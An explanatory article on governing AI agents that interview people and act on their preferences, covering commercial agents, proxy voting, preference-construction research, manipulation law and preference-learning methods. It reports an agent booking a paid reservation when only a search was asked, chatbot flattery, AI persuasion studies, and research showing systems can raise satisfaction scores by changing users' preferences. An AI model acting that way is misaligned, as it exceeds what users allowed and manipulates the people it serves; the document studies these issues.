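# Governance of AI Systems That Ask People What They Want and Act on the Answers

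## How these systems work

An elicit-and-act system is an AI system that asks people what they want, stores or models their answers, and acts on them. The person or group it acts for is its principal. Most such systems on sale in 2026 are called personal agents. The user describes a goal, and the software plans how to reach it and then sends the emails, fills in the forms or moves the money itself. Governing such a system means deciding what it may do in someone's name and who is accountable when it does the wrong thing.

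Several large companies offered agents of this kind to the general public in 2026. Meta released Muse to American adults on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent helps the user turn a goal into a plan and then continues on its own, even negotiating on the user's behalf. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, agents that live inside ChatGPT. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel arrangements and budgeting among their tasks. At first, only Pro subscribers could have one. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan at no extra cost, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*. The brokerage Robinhood also announced trading agents in September, for millions of users according to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. These are counts of people who can switch an agent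 on, and they give little indication of how many do. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, ended by asking whether people will use Muse.

### Ana's ten-minute interview

Ana, a hypothetical saver, connects one of these assistants to her accounts. It interviews her for ten minutes, and she says that she wants "safe growth" and "cares about the climate". The assistant then moves her savings between accounts and votes her fund shares.

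Products already on the market closely resemble both halves of the case. Penny, an assistant from the Canadian financial company Wealthsimple, prepares transfers and trades for the client to confirm, according to The Canadian Press' *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades* (2026). The American brokerage Public (2026) went further on 31 March, when it began rolling out agents that watch the markets, move money and trade on the customer's instructions.

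A fund holds shares in many companies, and those shares carry votes on matters such as directors and executive pay. The fund's manager ordinarily casts these votes. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the largest asset managers, under political and public pressure, have begun to pass some of that power to investors. Nearly 22 million retail investors at Vanguard can now pick from a menu of voting policies (Vanguard, 2026). An assistant with full access to Ana's account could therefore vote her fund shares by picking a policy for her.

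The start-up iconik built a system even closer to Ana's assistant, for people who own company shares directly. Its co-founder Alex Thaler told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that users fill in short adaptive surveys on environmental, social and governance topics and can skip any they like. The software builds a voting profile from the answers and votes the shares to match.

### The cycle, and who can step in

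The system works in a cycle in which it asks, infers, stores, acts, reports and accepts correction, then uses the corrected record to guide what it does next. Someone could intervene at every step, though not always the principal. The provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it on others or offers it to them, also have some control over the process. Meta is both the provider and the deployer of Muse. A bank that licensed an assistant and offered it to Ana would be only a deployer.

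A system can elicit what someone wants by interviewing them, surveying them, asking them to compare options or observing what they do. Public's agents ask the customer follow-up questions about timing, conditions and execution before the customer activates them, as CDO Magazine's *Public Launches AI Agents to Automate Trading Strategies* (2026) explains. Dots can start with much less information. Ortiz set one up with a tap, typed nothing further and began to get notifications about things it had flagged. A principal has power during an interview because she can refuse a question or volunteer information. But the provider writes the questions, or trains the model that generates them, and so has a large influence on which topics are left out.

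The system then has to infer what the person's answer means in practice, since a bank can't execute "safe growth" as an instruction. PayPal's *What is agentic commerce?* gives the example of a shopper who wants a sustainable carry-on bag for under $200. Any program can check the price, but the agent has to use the shopper's past preferences to work out what "sustainable" means, such as recycled materials. This step is the hardest for the principal to reach because it happens inside the model. Unless the system tells her its interpretation before acting, she will learn of a wrong interpretation only from its results. The provider can build in this check, and a deployer can insist on it.

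The system stores what it learns in a preference model, a representation of what the principal wants. This may be a text file of notes or a utility function, a formula that scores each possible outcome. Muse keeps details that a person mentioned only once, and the user can tell it to "forget" particular things. A dot keeps learning its user's preferences and standards of work, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. The principal can intervene at this stage if she can read and change the record, and if data she deletes is actually removed. But a tester of another assistant, Instinct, could not get his data deleted, according to a press report cited by Vogel (2026) in *EqualAI CEO*, an opinion piece by the head of an AI governance organisation.

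More people can intervene when the system acts than at any other point. The principal can refuse a particular action. The provider can build in a check. For example, a second agent called Sentinel runs alongside Muse and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, asking the user first where necessary. The business that the agent is dealing with can also refuse. Vogel quotes the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase refusing to let in unvetted outside agents, and reports that the brokerage Schwab is blocking unauthorised ones. A proposal in Fortune (2026) would give businesses a more selective option than a ban. The retailer would check each purchase against a rule that the user had approved and that the agent's provider had recorded and digitally signed; a bank transfer could trigger a new request for confirmation. This would catch an agent that exceeded its rule, but not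 a rule that misstated what the user meant, because the retailer sees only the rule.

The next step is reporting, which current products do in fairly good detail. Muse shows a full audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. The activity view that OpenAI announced in December lets users monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background work. Customers of Public can see which conditions an agent is evaluating and every trade it has made, according to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*. These records help the principal only if she looks at them, but a good log also lets an investigator reconstruct events later. In a simulated crisis that Vogel's organisation ran with senior executives, the audit trails were too thin for that. The company was imaginary and its governance was weak from the start, so the result is a reason to check audit trails but doesn't show how often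 they are too thin.

The last step is correction, in which the principal edits the stored record, reverses the action if she can, or withdraws the permission. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes how this went on Habermolt, a public platform Low and Duys built where AI agents debate on behalf of the people they have interviewed. Low and Duys had treated revision as an afterthought but came to think it mattered most. Users could return at any time and change what their agent had said for them. Getting them to return proved at least as hard as representing them well, even though the platform tried emailing people the position they were most likely to dispute. Low and Duys attribute this to low stakes, since people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome will change nothing. Ana has money at stake, so she may be more watchful, but even close attention won't let her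 correct everything. A bank may be able to move savings back, but once a company has counted the votes at its meeting, new instructions from Ana can affect only the next meeting.

### Surveys, recommenders, advisers and automation

Parts of this cycle are old, and four familiar things resemble it closely enough to cause confusion.

| | How it learns what someone wants | Who chooses | Who carries out the choice |
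|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Asks | Whoever uses the results | Whoever uses the results |
| Recommender | Infers it from behaviour | The user | The user |
| Adviser | Asks | The person | The person |
| Ordinary automation | Does not find out; follows a fixed instruction | The person, in advance | The machine |
| Elicit-and-act system | Asks, and often observes as well | The system, within its permission | The system |

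A chatbot that answers questions about pensions is an adviser in this sense, as is a human financial planner whose client places the orders. A standing order that pays the rent each month is ordinary automation.

Some real products fall close to these boundaries. Wealthsimple's Penny fills in the contact and amount of a transfer, but one of the company's software directors says hitting send is "an action that the user alone can take". For a client who reads the screen carefully, Penny is something like an adviser that also does the clerical work, but a client who taps without reading has left the choice to the system. Public's agents are near the border with automation. Public assures customers in its launch text that an agent "only ever does what you tell it to do", which may well be true once a trading rule is live. The agent differs from a standing order because the customer first describes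 an aim in ordinary language and the software turns it into a rule.

Vanguard's voting programme illustrates the difference. An investor picks a policy with one click, and that policy then governs votes at the companies her fund holds, according to a Vanguard promotional video. No system infers what she wants. The link with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which Vanguard launched in April 2026, only describes the programme and sends the investor a web address where she can make her own selection. If Ana's assistant picked the same policy for her based on one remark about the climate, the votes would be identical, but they would be based on the assistant's guess instead of her choice.

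### How many principals, and how many times they say yes

Ana's assistant has one principal. A system that interviewed every member of a tenants' association and then set the building's budget would have many, and they would want different things. Even if the system understood each tenant perfectly, somebody would still have to choose a rule for combining their wishes and decide how much weight each should get. In Habermolt, for example, each agent represents one person, and a ranking method combines the agents' rankings to select one winning statement.

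Systems also differ in how often they have to ask. An approval is a person's agreement to one action before the system takes it. Standing authority is permission that covers future actions without a new approval each time. Penny works by approval. Public's agents work by standing authority and trade "the moment the conditions are met". Muse uses both. It checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, but does much of its other work without asking. The balance can shift as a product matures. ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, launched with user approval for purchases, but Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reported that the company expects people to eventually delegate within limits on spending, category or time.

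People can easily mistake permission to use a tool for approval of what the system does with it. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, a first-hand review, Voorhees (2026) describes a new dot that starts with access only to its own cloud computer and requests each further tool when a task needs it. Voorhees found the requests natural and well paced. But a yes to "may I use your email?" can cover every later message unless another limit applies, so a request that feels small can grant standing authority. Meta lets Muse users grant permission to read mail separately from permission to send it, and Vogel argues that assistants in general should separate the two.

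If the assistant showed Ana each transfer and each vote after the interview and she said yes, it had her approval. If it acted on the ten-minute interview alone, it was relying on standing authority, which she may never have given it.

### What people stand to gain, and what could go wrong

The case for these systems is strongest where people now make no choice. Thaler (2023) says that 12% of individual investors vote their shares, and blames a process in which ballots arrive with little context and the owner of a diversified portfolio could spend hundreds of hours on them. This diagnosis deserves some caution because Thaler was selling iconik, which is said to reduce the work to minutes. Even so, the right comparison for an automated vote is no vote for most shareholders, and the manager's vote for most fund investors. There is some evidence that investors want a say, since 57% of those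 in Vanguard's own research wanted to take part in voting programmes.

These systems also help people who lack expertise. A customer of Public can describe a strategy without knowing how to write a conditional order, and Penny advises clients on how to make the most of retirement contributions, a question some people would otherwise pay an adviser to answer or never ask. Vogel writes that for people stretched by demanding jobs, caregiving or a disability, the help "can be transformative". The article offers no data for this, but it is easy to see how it could happen. Someone who cannot manage a bank's website alone may now have to give a relative the password and trust them not to misuse it. An assistant with narrow permissions and a readable log could give that person more control over their money.

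Against all this stand three worries.

One problem is that nobody is held responsible for the outcome. Suppose a transfer loses Ana money. She did not choose it, her bank carried out a valid instruction, and the provider can point to the answers she gave in the interview. Shoppers may soon face the same problem on a smaller scale. The payments news site PYMNTS notes that if an agent misreads a buyer's preferences and buys a more expensive product, the buyer may call the charge unauthorised while the bank calls it valid.

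Another problem is that nobody may have thought the vote through. Ana may never have read the shareholder resolution on which her vote counted, and the assistant may only have matched it to a remark she made. Investment advisers already face a version of this problem. Brian Daly, who directs the investment management division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in January 2026 that advisers may use AI to help decide proxy votes. He added that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

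People can agree to use one of these systems without agreeing to each action it takes. Vogel retells how Jason Yeh, an investor, asked his assistant, Instinct, to find open dinner reservations. He had agreed only to a search, but Instinct booked a table, and he ended up with a $200 cancellation fee. Similarly, Ana agreed to an interview and answered sincerely, but she may never have agreed to the particular transfer or vote made on the basis of her answers.

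## What an answer shows, and how asking shapes it

Ana was sincere when she asked for "safe growth", but those words could express at least four kinds of fact about her. The assistant has to settle which kind they express before it can pick a fund.

Economists treat preferring A to B as ranking A above B. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this leaves open what the ranking represents. It could be a disposition to choose A, a greater liking for A, or a considered judgement that A is better. These can easily differ, as when a smoker reaches for a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't. From here on, a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another that lasts beyond the moment of asking. An interest is what is good for a person, whether or not she wants it. A judgement is what she thinks right, for reasons she could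 give. A passing inclination is a pull she feels when asked but would not feel a week later.

| Reading | What Ana would mean by "safe growth" | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Between a steady fund and a volatile one with a higher expected return, she would take the steady one, this month and next | Buy the steady fund |
| Interest | She wants whatever will leave her well off when she needs the money, and supposes that this means low risk | Find out when she needs it; over thirty years, a very cautious fund may serve her badly |
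| Judgement | She thinks it wrong to gamble with money that her children may depend on | Follow the reason, and ask her about cases it doesn't settle |
| Passing inclination | She read about a market fall at breakfast | Wait, then ask again |

More than one row may apply to her, but an assistant that records her answer as "risk tolerance: low" has already chosen the first.

### Does acting on the answer respect her?

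The natural defence of acting on such answers is that it respects people. Ana said what she wanted and the system did it, with no expert overruling her. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Ana has a settled preference about the matter.
2. Her answer reports that preference.
3. She still has it when the system acts.
4. Respecting a person consists in satisfying her preferences.

If all four are true, acting on her answer respects her. The first three are largely questions of fact, and psychologists have been testing them for more than fifty years.

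Much of the research on how asking shapes answers counts against the idea that people have settled preferences to report. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic says he thinks the evidence shows that people often construct a preference while answering the question. He illustrates this with a joke in which a baseball umpire says pitches "ain't nothing till I call them".

In the classic demonstration, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, worth $3.95 on average. The other offered a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2, worth $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone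 with a settled ranking should ask more for the bet they chose. Yet 73% of the students asked more for the other bet every time they had chosen the safer one. They rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they reversed them, so the reversals didn't come from indifference. The effect was weaker but still present when 14 students played for real money.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually too little. People who are choosing have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight. The effect also occurs without risk. In a later experiment that Slovic describes, people considered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74% took the earlier payment, but when asked what cash sum they would accept today in exchange for each, 75% put a higher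 value on the later one. An assistant could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which of two savings products Ana prefers, depending on whether it asks her to choose one or to say what each is worth to her.

Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals. They raised the stakes, put the money on the desk in front of people, and ran the studies themselves in case the presence of psychologists was making people behave oddly. The reversals persisted until experimenters built markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This gives some support to the view that people have settled preferences, because it shows that they can become consistent, but a ten-minute interview has none of those features. The view is more plausible for easy questions than for the ones an assistant most needs to ask, where the options are close or unfamiliar. Ana surely has a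 settled preference against losing everything, for example, and her interviewer could rely on it.

One set of experiments casts doubt on the premise that an answer reports a preference. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces. On some rounds, the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People reported only 13% of the swaps, and otherwise gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

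The trick also works on moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park and had them rate 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale appeared to have agreed that they should. When asked to read out and explain their ratings, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed answers, and many argued coherently for it. Strong views gave only partial protection, since 31% of reversals went undetected even when people had rated the statement at the very end of the scale.

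Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people who seem to miss the swap see it and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which showed the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, the same people identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Of the ten who had never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. When the photographs were of faces, 23 other people identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Neither version tested moral opinions, so people in the park survey may still have missed the swaps.

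The dispute makes little practical difference for an assistant that reads a summary back to its user, because the user's silence is poor evidence of agreement either way. Ana may let "you want low risk" pass because she hasn't noticed that it differs from what she said, or she may notice and assume that the assistant has its reasons.

A defender could reply that an answer can settle what someone wants rather than report an existing preference, much as a promise settles what someone will do. Ana might settle the matter by saying "low risk, please", even if she had no view until then. This seems right for simple cases such as ordering from a menu, where the customer knows that the kitchen will start cooking. But it works for Ana only if she knew that the assistant would move money based on her answer.

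Even if a person knows what she wants when she answers, her answer must still be true of her when the assistant acts. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how stable people's answers to hard moral choices are. They asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain, their time on the waiting list and their number of elderly dependents. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the layout reshuffled. The researchers scored stability as the share of times a person shown the same pair chose the patient she chose more often, so the lowest possible score is 50%.

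In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. About 99% of answers matched the person's own usual choice on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% did on the three that divided people. Only 5 of the 52 never departed from their usual choices. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Answers varied most when the person's own priorities ranked the two patients nearly equally.

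The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session. Two models of the same person, built from different days, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Models of an imaginary person who always applied one rule agreed on 89%, so some of the disagreement comes from the modelling and the rest from the people. The study is limited because 30 of the 82 people recruited dropped out or answered too little, and because the reshuffling makes it hard to separate the effect of time from that of layout. Even so, preference models of the same person may differ noticeably when built on different days.

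If people's answers vary mainly on close calls, a system that acts on yesterday's answer does little wrong to the person who gave it, because she was nearly undecided anyway. That reasoning is fine when she alone bears the result, but it doesn't address the harm to a patient who misses out on a kidney because of her answer.

Sometimes a person really does change her mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both instructions are clear. Always following the latest one would make her first instruction pointless, but always following the first would bind her to it permanently. Asking again helps when answers merely vary from one asking to the next,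 but it won't help here because Alice will just repeat what she wants now.

The last premise, that respecting people means satisfying their preferences, is the weakest. If a stranger broke into Ana's account and moved her savings exactly where she would have moved them, the stranger would satisfy her preference but still wrong her. And a friend who asks "Are you sure?" before helping may respect her more than one who obeys at once.

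Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that assist people across many parts of life. A bare ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, which a system needs to extend the ranking to new cases. Ana may want low risk because losses frighten her or because she is buying a house in the spring, and a new five-year bond would suit her only in the first case. Some values are also hard to rank. A person choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may have no preference, yet a scoring formula will produce one. People also adapt to what they have, so someone who has learned to expect little may ask for little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold a system to standards that fit its role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects. They accept that matching preferences can be good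 enough for narrow jobs like grocery shopping or planning a trip, where people trade off cost and quality without much anguish.

The worry is paternalism, because Ana asked for an assistant and other people are now deciding what a good one would do for her. Negotiated standards reduce this worry but don't remove it, since she may have lost the negotiation. Still, professions such as law already work this way. A solicitor takes a client's instructions and is also expected to say when they are unwise.

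A more modest version of the argument still holds. Acting on Ana's answer respects her if she had a view or knowingly formed one, understood what the assistant would do with her answer, and can still take it back. But this version doesn't account for the possibility that the assistant's questions helped produce her answer.

### How asking moves the answer

Changing only the wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. In one experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, most people preferred saving 200 for certain to a gamble on saving everyone. Only 22% chose the same programme when it was described as one under which 400 people would certainly die. An assistant could ask Ana about a 10% chance of losing money or a 90% chance of keeping it, but it has no neutral wording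 to use instead.

Order matters partly because people use early figures as starting points, as the students pricing bets did. If the interview opens with last year's best return, Ana may judge every later figure against it. Survey researchers can shuffle their questions so that such effects average out across many people, but an assistant interviewing one person can't do this because it gets only one order.

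A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. People leave a pre-ticked box alone because they agree with it, because they don't care, or because they take the tick as a recommendation, and the stored record doesn't show which.

Flattery is harder to spot. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) reports a mild form of it. Twelve people in the UK helped build AI agents that would represent their views on household energy. A language model drafted a description of each person from a survey, and the person corrected it in an interview. The drafts tended to be complimentary, and some people were torn between enjoying the compliment and correcting it. One, whose draft called him environmentally responsible, said that "whether I really am is another matter". If Ana's assistant wrongly writes that she cares deeply about the climate, she has to describe herself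 less favourably to correct it.

Some of Fell's participants also moved towards their agents' views. One man had opposed automated control of his appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he decided that he objected only to control by other companies and would happily use smart controls himself. The change may well be an improvement, but if someone later compared his views with his agent's, the two would agree partly because he had changed his mind. Ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, yet on new questions the match was mixed. With so few participants, the study shows that people can move towards their agents but gives little indication of how often they do.

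Nobody had told those agents to persuade anyone. When researchers give that instruction, the effects can be large. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either a human or the AI model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports tests of 19 models on almost 77,000 people, in which personal details helped only a little. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The two studies differ on how much a stored profile like Ana's would help a persuader. Both measured opinions on public questions, and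 people may be more careful about their savings.

### What a system can gain by changing its user

A developer doesn't have to ask for persuasion to get it. Carroll and colleagues show this with a small piece of mathematics. Let θₜ stand for a person's state of mind at step t, including preferences, beliefs and moods, and let R(θₜ, aₜ) be the score that she would then give to the system's action aₜ. A developer who trains the system to keep her satisfied over H steps is asking it to maximise

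R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + … + R(θ_H₋₁, a_H₋₁).

But the system's actions can change θ, so it can raise the total either by serving her better or by making her easier to please.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob hates the first dose and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later dose at +100. Over H steps the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). If leaving Bob alone scores zero, converting him scores higher when H is 3 or more. Similarly, an assistant scored on Ana's satisfaction with each monthly report could do better by teaching her to be content with poor returns than by finding good ones.

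Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return from the second to the first. If the system can earn a higher long-run average score in the second state than in the first, then over a long enough period every best strategy includes moving the person to the second state. Shortening the period doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait raises the score immediately and reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

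Choosing whose scores to count isn't an easy fix either. Carroll and colleagues compared eight options and found problems with all of them. Counting only the person's final verdict lets the system shape that verdict. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings comes close to this, which would help explain why chatbots flatter the people who rate them. Counting only the person's initial views can trap her in them. For example, a therapy chatbot would keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that its user might have outgrown. The most cautious option allows only actions that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

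These results describe ideal strategies in simple models, and they don't show that any product on sale behaves this way. They do show that a high satisfaction score can't prove good service, because a system that had changed its user would also get one. Carroll and colleagues concede that the same numbers could describe welcome influence. The sums would not change if the conspiracy theories were replaced with a difficult course that Bob dreads and later loves. Distinguishing welcome from unwelcome influence requires looking at how the influence works.

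### Manipulation and the European ban

Manipulation here means influence that a person or a training process selects because it changes what someone chooses, and that works by bypassing her weighing of reasons. One useful test is whether the influence would stop working if she knew why the system was using it. That knowledge usually removes the effect of flattery but not of a good argument.

A question can be truthful and still be leading. For example, the assistant might say to Ana, "American shares roughly halved in value twice between 2000 and 2009. Would you like to keep your savings safe?" The first sentence is true and relevant, but it omits the recoveries that followed, and the second implies that caution has no downside.

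Suppose that training favoured this wording because savers who hear it pick a cautious fund that earns the provider higher fees. If the assistant told Ana this, she would probably discount the question, which makes it manipulative even though every word is true. If a careless developer had written it instead, the question would be biased but not manipulative, because nobody would have selected the wording for its effect. Ana would still be just as misled. If the assistant went on to mention the recoveries and the cost of caution, she could weigh the matter for herself, and the leading start would do little harm.

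The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 5 covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion rule bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

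This would catch an assistant that lied to Ana to get her savings into a worthless fund. The provider couldn't defend itself by saying it meant her no harm, because intent to harm isn't required, according to the Act's preamble. The truthful leading question is much more likely to fall outside the ban. It deceives nobody in the ordinary sense, and a slightly higher fee may not count as significant harm to one saver, even if the same question costs a million savers a great deal in total. The careless version is even less likely to be covered, because it isn't purposeful.

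The ban is also hard to apply to gradual influence like the kind that changed Bob, because there may be no single decision to point to. The evidence on constructed preferences makes it hard to prove another condition, that Ana would have decided otherwise. An investigator would need to know how she would have answered a fair question, and she may have had no answer until someone asked. Comparing groups is easier. A provider could ask similar savers the question in several wordings and publish how far their choices differ, but Article 5 doesn't require this.

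## How a system learns preferences and decides whether to ask again

Ana's assistant has to turn her answers into an estimate of what she wants, then decide whether the estimate is good enough to act on. Developers have several methods for making the estimate and a simple rule for the decision. The rule can go badly wrong when one answer merely repeats another.

### Learning from choices

One common method shows a person two options at a time and records which she picks. The system assumes that each option has a utility, a number for how much she wants it, and that she usually picks the option with the higher number. Her chance of choosing A over B is then

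P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB))),

where uA and uB are the utilities and b is how reliably she picks the option she prefers. If the utilities are equal, the formula gives 0.5. If b(uA − uB) is 3, it gives 0.95. To learn about Ana, the system searches for the utilities that make her actual choices most likely. The formula goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Luce in 1959, as *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes. It fits the kidney experiments of Boerstler and colleagues, in which people's answers varied most when they ranked the two patients nearly equally.

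A system can infer only the product b(uA − uB) from choices, not b and uA − uB separately. A saver with a mild preference who answers carefully can therefore leave the same record as a saver with a strong preference who answers carelessly.

The formula also assumes that one number can capture everything a person cares about in an option, and that each comparison is independent of the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these among the assumptions that real data often violate. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's choices can form a circle when different features decide different comparisons. Ana might prefer fund A to B for its fees, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its climate record. No set of utilities can match all three preferences, but the software will still assign a utility to each fund.

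### Learning from conversation

Asking people to compare pairs of options can't reveal a concern that the options don't include. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tried interviews instead, an approach they called generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new questions. The topics were which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, the model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge. The study's 388 participants also included people who instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled ready-made examples.

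Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs on all three subjects, although the sample was too small to be confident about the result for the bread subject. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing. People could also misstate their preferences in writing. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu, which a system enforcing the written rule would have rejected.

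Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's views. Interviewed people answered the test questions much as the paragraph writers did. This is somewhat reassuring, but comparing groups would miss individuals whose views moved in opposite directions.

GPT-4 chose its questions by following a written instruction, while later systems calculate which question to ask. The system in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) picks the pair of options expected to reveal the most about a person's preferences. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to investors, and is the closest of these systems to Ana's assistant. It keeps 200 candidate descriptions of the investor, each giving different weights to things like risk and fees, and every answer shifts probability towards the candidates that fit it. A language model converts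 free-text remarks into the same kind of evidence. The starting probabilities come from an American survey of investors, so the system initially treats someone who owns cryptocurrency as a probable risk-taker.

GUIDE stops asking once its ranking of portfolios has been stable for several rounds. It reached good recommendations in fewer questions than earlier systems, but only in tests on simulated investors whose preferences were fixed. Real investors may form their preferences as they answer. GUIDE also sets b at 2 for every investor, so it treats everyone as equally careful in answering.

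### Notes in a file

Many consumer assistants keep notes in plain text. In an example from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a user remarks "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saves the preference without being asked. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) reports that most commercial agents have memory on by default and warns that some of what they store may be hidden from the user.

Ana can read and correct a visible note, which she could hardly do with 200 weighted candidates. But "prefers low risk" does not show how sure the system is or what it asked her. The note would be the same after a leading question as after an hour's discussion. It may also go out of date, a problem that *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) raises for agents that ask now about tasks they expect to do later.

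A system can record preferences as both numbers and sentences. In an experiment reported in *From Weights to Words* (2026), a numerical model learned from people's choices and stated its conclusions in short sentences, such as "You value Tradition Adherence", which people could affirm or remove. Requiring a response keeps the system from treating silence as agreement. The sentences leave out the probability, so the system also has to keep the numerical record.

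### Updating on Ana's answers

Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities, that Ana is cautious or that she is growth-seeking, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. It asks how much risk she wants, and she says "low". The assistant expects that answer with probability 0.8 from a cautious saver and 0.3 from a growth-seeking one, who might have just read about a market fall. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

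P(cautious, given "low") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73.

If Ana gives a second, independent answer of the same kind, the assistant repeats the calculation from its new starting point:

(0.73 × 0.8) / (0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3) = 0.88.

"Independent" here means that once we know which type of saver Ana is, her first answer doesn't help predict her second.

The result is only as accurate as the 0.8 and the 0.3, which a person or a model had to supply. It also covers only the possibilities on the list. If Ana says "low" because she is buying a house in the spring, the assistant will grow more confident that she is a cautious person and may never learn about the house. Language models can also weigh the evidence wrongly. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that models taking part in a simulated conversation judged the user more favourably than models that passively received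 the same evidence.

### When to ask and when to act

A system also needs an incentive to ask, since it could just act on its best guess. Assistance games provide one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a version in which a human and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what determines it. The machine can do well only by finding out what the human wants, so it has an incentive to watch, ask and accept correction. Training on human ratings gives a weaker incentive, because a confident answer may earn a high rating immediately.

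For years, researchers could solve these games only in tiny worlds. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible structures they had in mind. When the assistant built a wall too high and the player knocked off one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Real players needed fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert. However, the method depends on an accurate model of how people behave. Each player also had a fixed house to build, whereas Ana may not have such a definite plan for her savings.

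The decision whether to ask comes down to a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the system's best guess is right, L the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking, including the user's time and annoyance. Acting now has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. If asking is certain to settle the matter, it costs c and there is no further loss. The system should therefore ask when

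(1 − p) × L > c.

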